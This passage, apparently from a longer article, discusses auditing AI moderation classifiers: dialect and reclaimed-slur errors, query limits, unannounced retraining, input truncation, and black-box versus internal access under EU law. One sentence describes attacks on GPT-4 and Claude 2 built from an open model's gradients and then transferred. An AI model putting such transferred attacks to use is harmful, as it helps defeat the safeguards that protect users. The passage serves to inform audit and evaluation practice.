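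Some of the error rates in such audits depend on the threshold the auditors set. On a set of statements that insult groups mostly without slurs, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful ones and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its scores still ranked the statements fairly well, reaching 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones. Websites that use these services choose their own thresholds, so an audit of the service doesn't show what a particular website deletes.

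By 2026 many moderation systems were language models or worked alongside them, but similar problems remained. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) studied filters that screen requests to image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 requests in five English dialects. One open filter, NSFW-T, scored a harmless description of an unmade bed 0.07 for toxicity in standard American English and 0.69 in African American English.

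| | Standard American | African American | Jamaican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that NSFW-T flagged | 15.6% | 32.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful requests that OpenAI's filter caught | 30.0% | 26.9% | 25.4% |

The errors went in different directions, and NSFW-T was more lenient for speakers of Jamaican English, so "biased against dialect" is too simple a description of either filter.

To check whether the filters were reacting to any unfamiliar spelling, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard requests until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, as measured by a separate network. The typos did not reproduce the effect, which is good evidence that features of the dialects caused it. Those features include word choice, since GPT-5.4 also replaced some words. Kim and colleagues could also retrain NSFW-T because its design is public, which outsiders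 cannot do with OpenAI's filter. When the training data contained equal amounts of each dialect, the gap disappeared.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (November 2026) returned to reclaimed slurs, testing systems on 300 posts that members of the affected communities had labelled. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, and most of the systems were less accurate than a program that always answers "reclaimed" would be. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, along with nearly all the derogatory ones.

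This is clear evidence about which posts WildGuard flags, but it's a harsh test of its understanding. The labellers were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group in question, whereas WildGuard received only the text. Its developers also built it to screen chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

Some newer systems read their moderation policy as part of the input, so an auditor can change the policy as well as the post. Chance and Chang amended the policy for Google's ShieldGemma to state that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the change made the system more lenient but no better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory use. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests a slight improvement, but the system also became more likely to miss real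 abuse.

### Obstacles to testing from outside

Query limits restrict which methods an auditor can use. Perspective allowed one query per second, so a million queries would take more than eleven days. Hartmann and colleagues calculated Shapley values for individual words, which requires querying many altered copies of each sentence. They did this only for sentences that the services had misclassified, in two of their four datasets, and it still took two weeks of continuous requests for Perspective and Microsoft.

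The system may also change during or after the audit. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. *Bye Bye Perspective API* reports that when researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A ranking that used these scores to compare 37 language models also changed. OpenAI can likewise change its moderation model without changing the model's name. Auditors can repeat their queries at intervals, as Hartmann and colleagues did in the summer of 2024 with consistent results, but they can't query an old version.

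Perspective closes on December 31, 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts, which researchers can compare with the scores of later systems. After the closure, nobody will be able to test hypotheses about Perspective on new sentences, and researchers will have only the record of its past inputs and outputs, which Ashby called the "protocol".

Undocumented processing around the model can also mislead an auditor. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its published documentation didn't mention. An auditor who put an insult after that point might have concluded that the model rated the insult as harmless, when the model had never received it. Kim and colleagues avoided this confusion by testing an open image generator separately from its filters. The generator handled dialect about as well as standard English, so they could trace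 the problem with dialect to the filters.

A provider could also treat an auditor's inputs differently from other customers' inputs. Requests usually include an account key, which could identify the auditor, and anyone can download the HateCheck sentences and train a system to pass them. Sending new test sentences from ordinary customer accounts makes this harder, but no set of outputs can rule it out.

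### How much access does an audit need?

Casper and colleagues see obstacles like these as reasons to give auditors more than black-box access. They mainly argue that queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out without further assumptions. They also note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way.

Internal access, they argue, can sometimes provide evidence that a model does not behave in a certain way. For instance, an auditor might want to know whether a language model panders to its users' politics. Submitting conversations can only produce examples of pandering. But if no probe can distinguish conservative users from liberal ones in the model's activations, the model is unlikely to treat them differently. The reasoning is sound, but a probe can miss information that is there, and a capable model would almost certainly encode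 a political view that the user has just stated. Such a test would not help with the face classifiers, since skin colour is visible in the pixels.

Their argument about searching for failures is stronger, because the search takes much less computation with access to gradients. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the gradients of an open model to create inputs, then trying those inputs on the closed models.

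The case for outside testing is partly practical. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box tests work on any system whatever its design, are easy to repeat, and carry fewer of the risks of deeper access. Buolamwini and Gebru could test three companies' products on the same portraits and compare the results directly. White-box access would have added nothing to their main finding, because inspecting the weights of a system that mislabels a third of darker-skinned women would not change that error rate.

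Outside testing sometimes requires permission. Researchers had to apply to Jigsaw for access to Perspective, and Jigsaw's criteria for accepting them were unclear. Gender Shades excluded Google because the company had no public gender classifier at the time.

Access to the weights might not have explained the failures either. The best evidence about causes came from training examples, from the people who labelled them and from retraining on different data. Casper and colleagues call access to much of this information "outside-the-box" access. They suggest that auditors could limit leaks by working at the company's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants, or by running their analyses remotely on the company's servers without receiving the weights.

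### Access under European law

European Union law grants some of this access, but mainly to people with an official role. The Digital Services Act, as adopted in 2022, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors the data they need. It also lets researchers approved by a national regulator request data to study risks to society. These obligations apply to the platforms and search engines, not to companies that only sell moderation services, and the provision for researchers mentions data but not model weights.

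The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission can request access to a model's API or source code. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, national authorities can demand documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, source code.

Neither law gives self-appointed auditors a general right to query a commercial classifier or look inside it. A team that wanted to repeat Gender Shades on a current product would still need the company to offer that product to the public.
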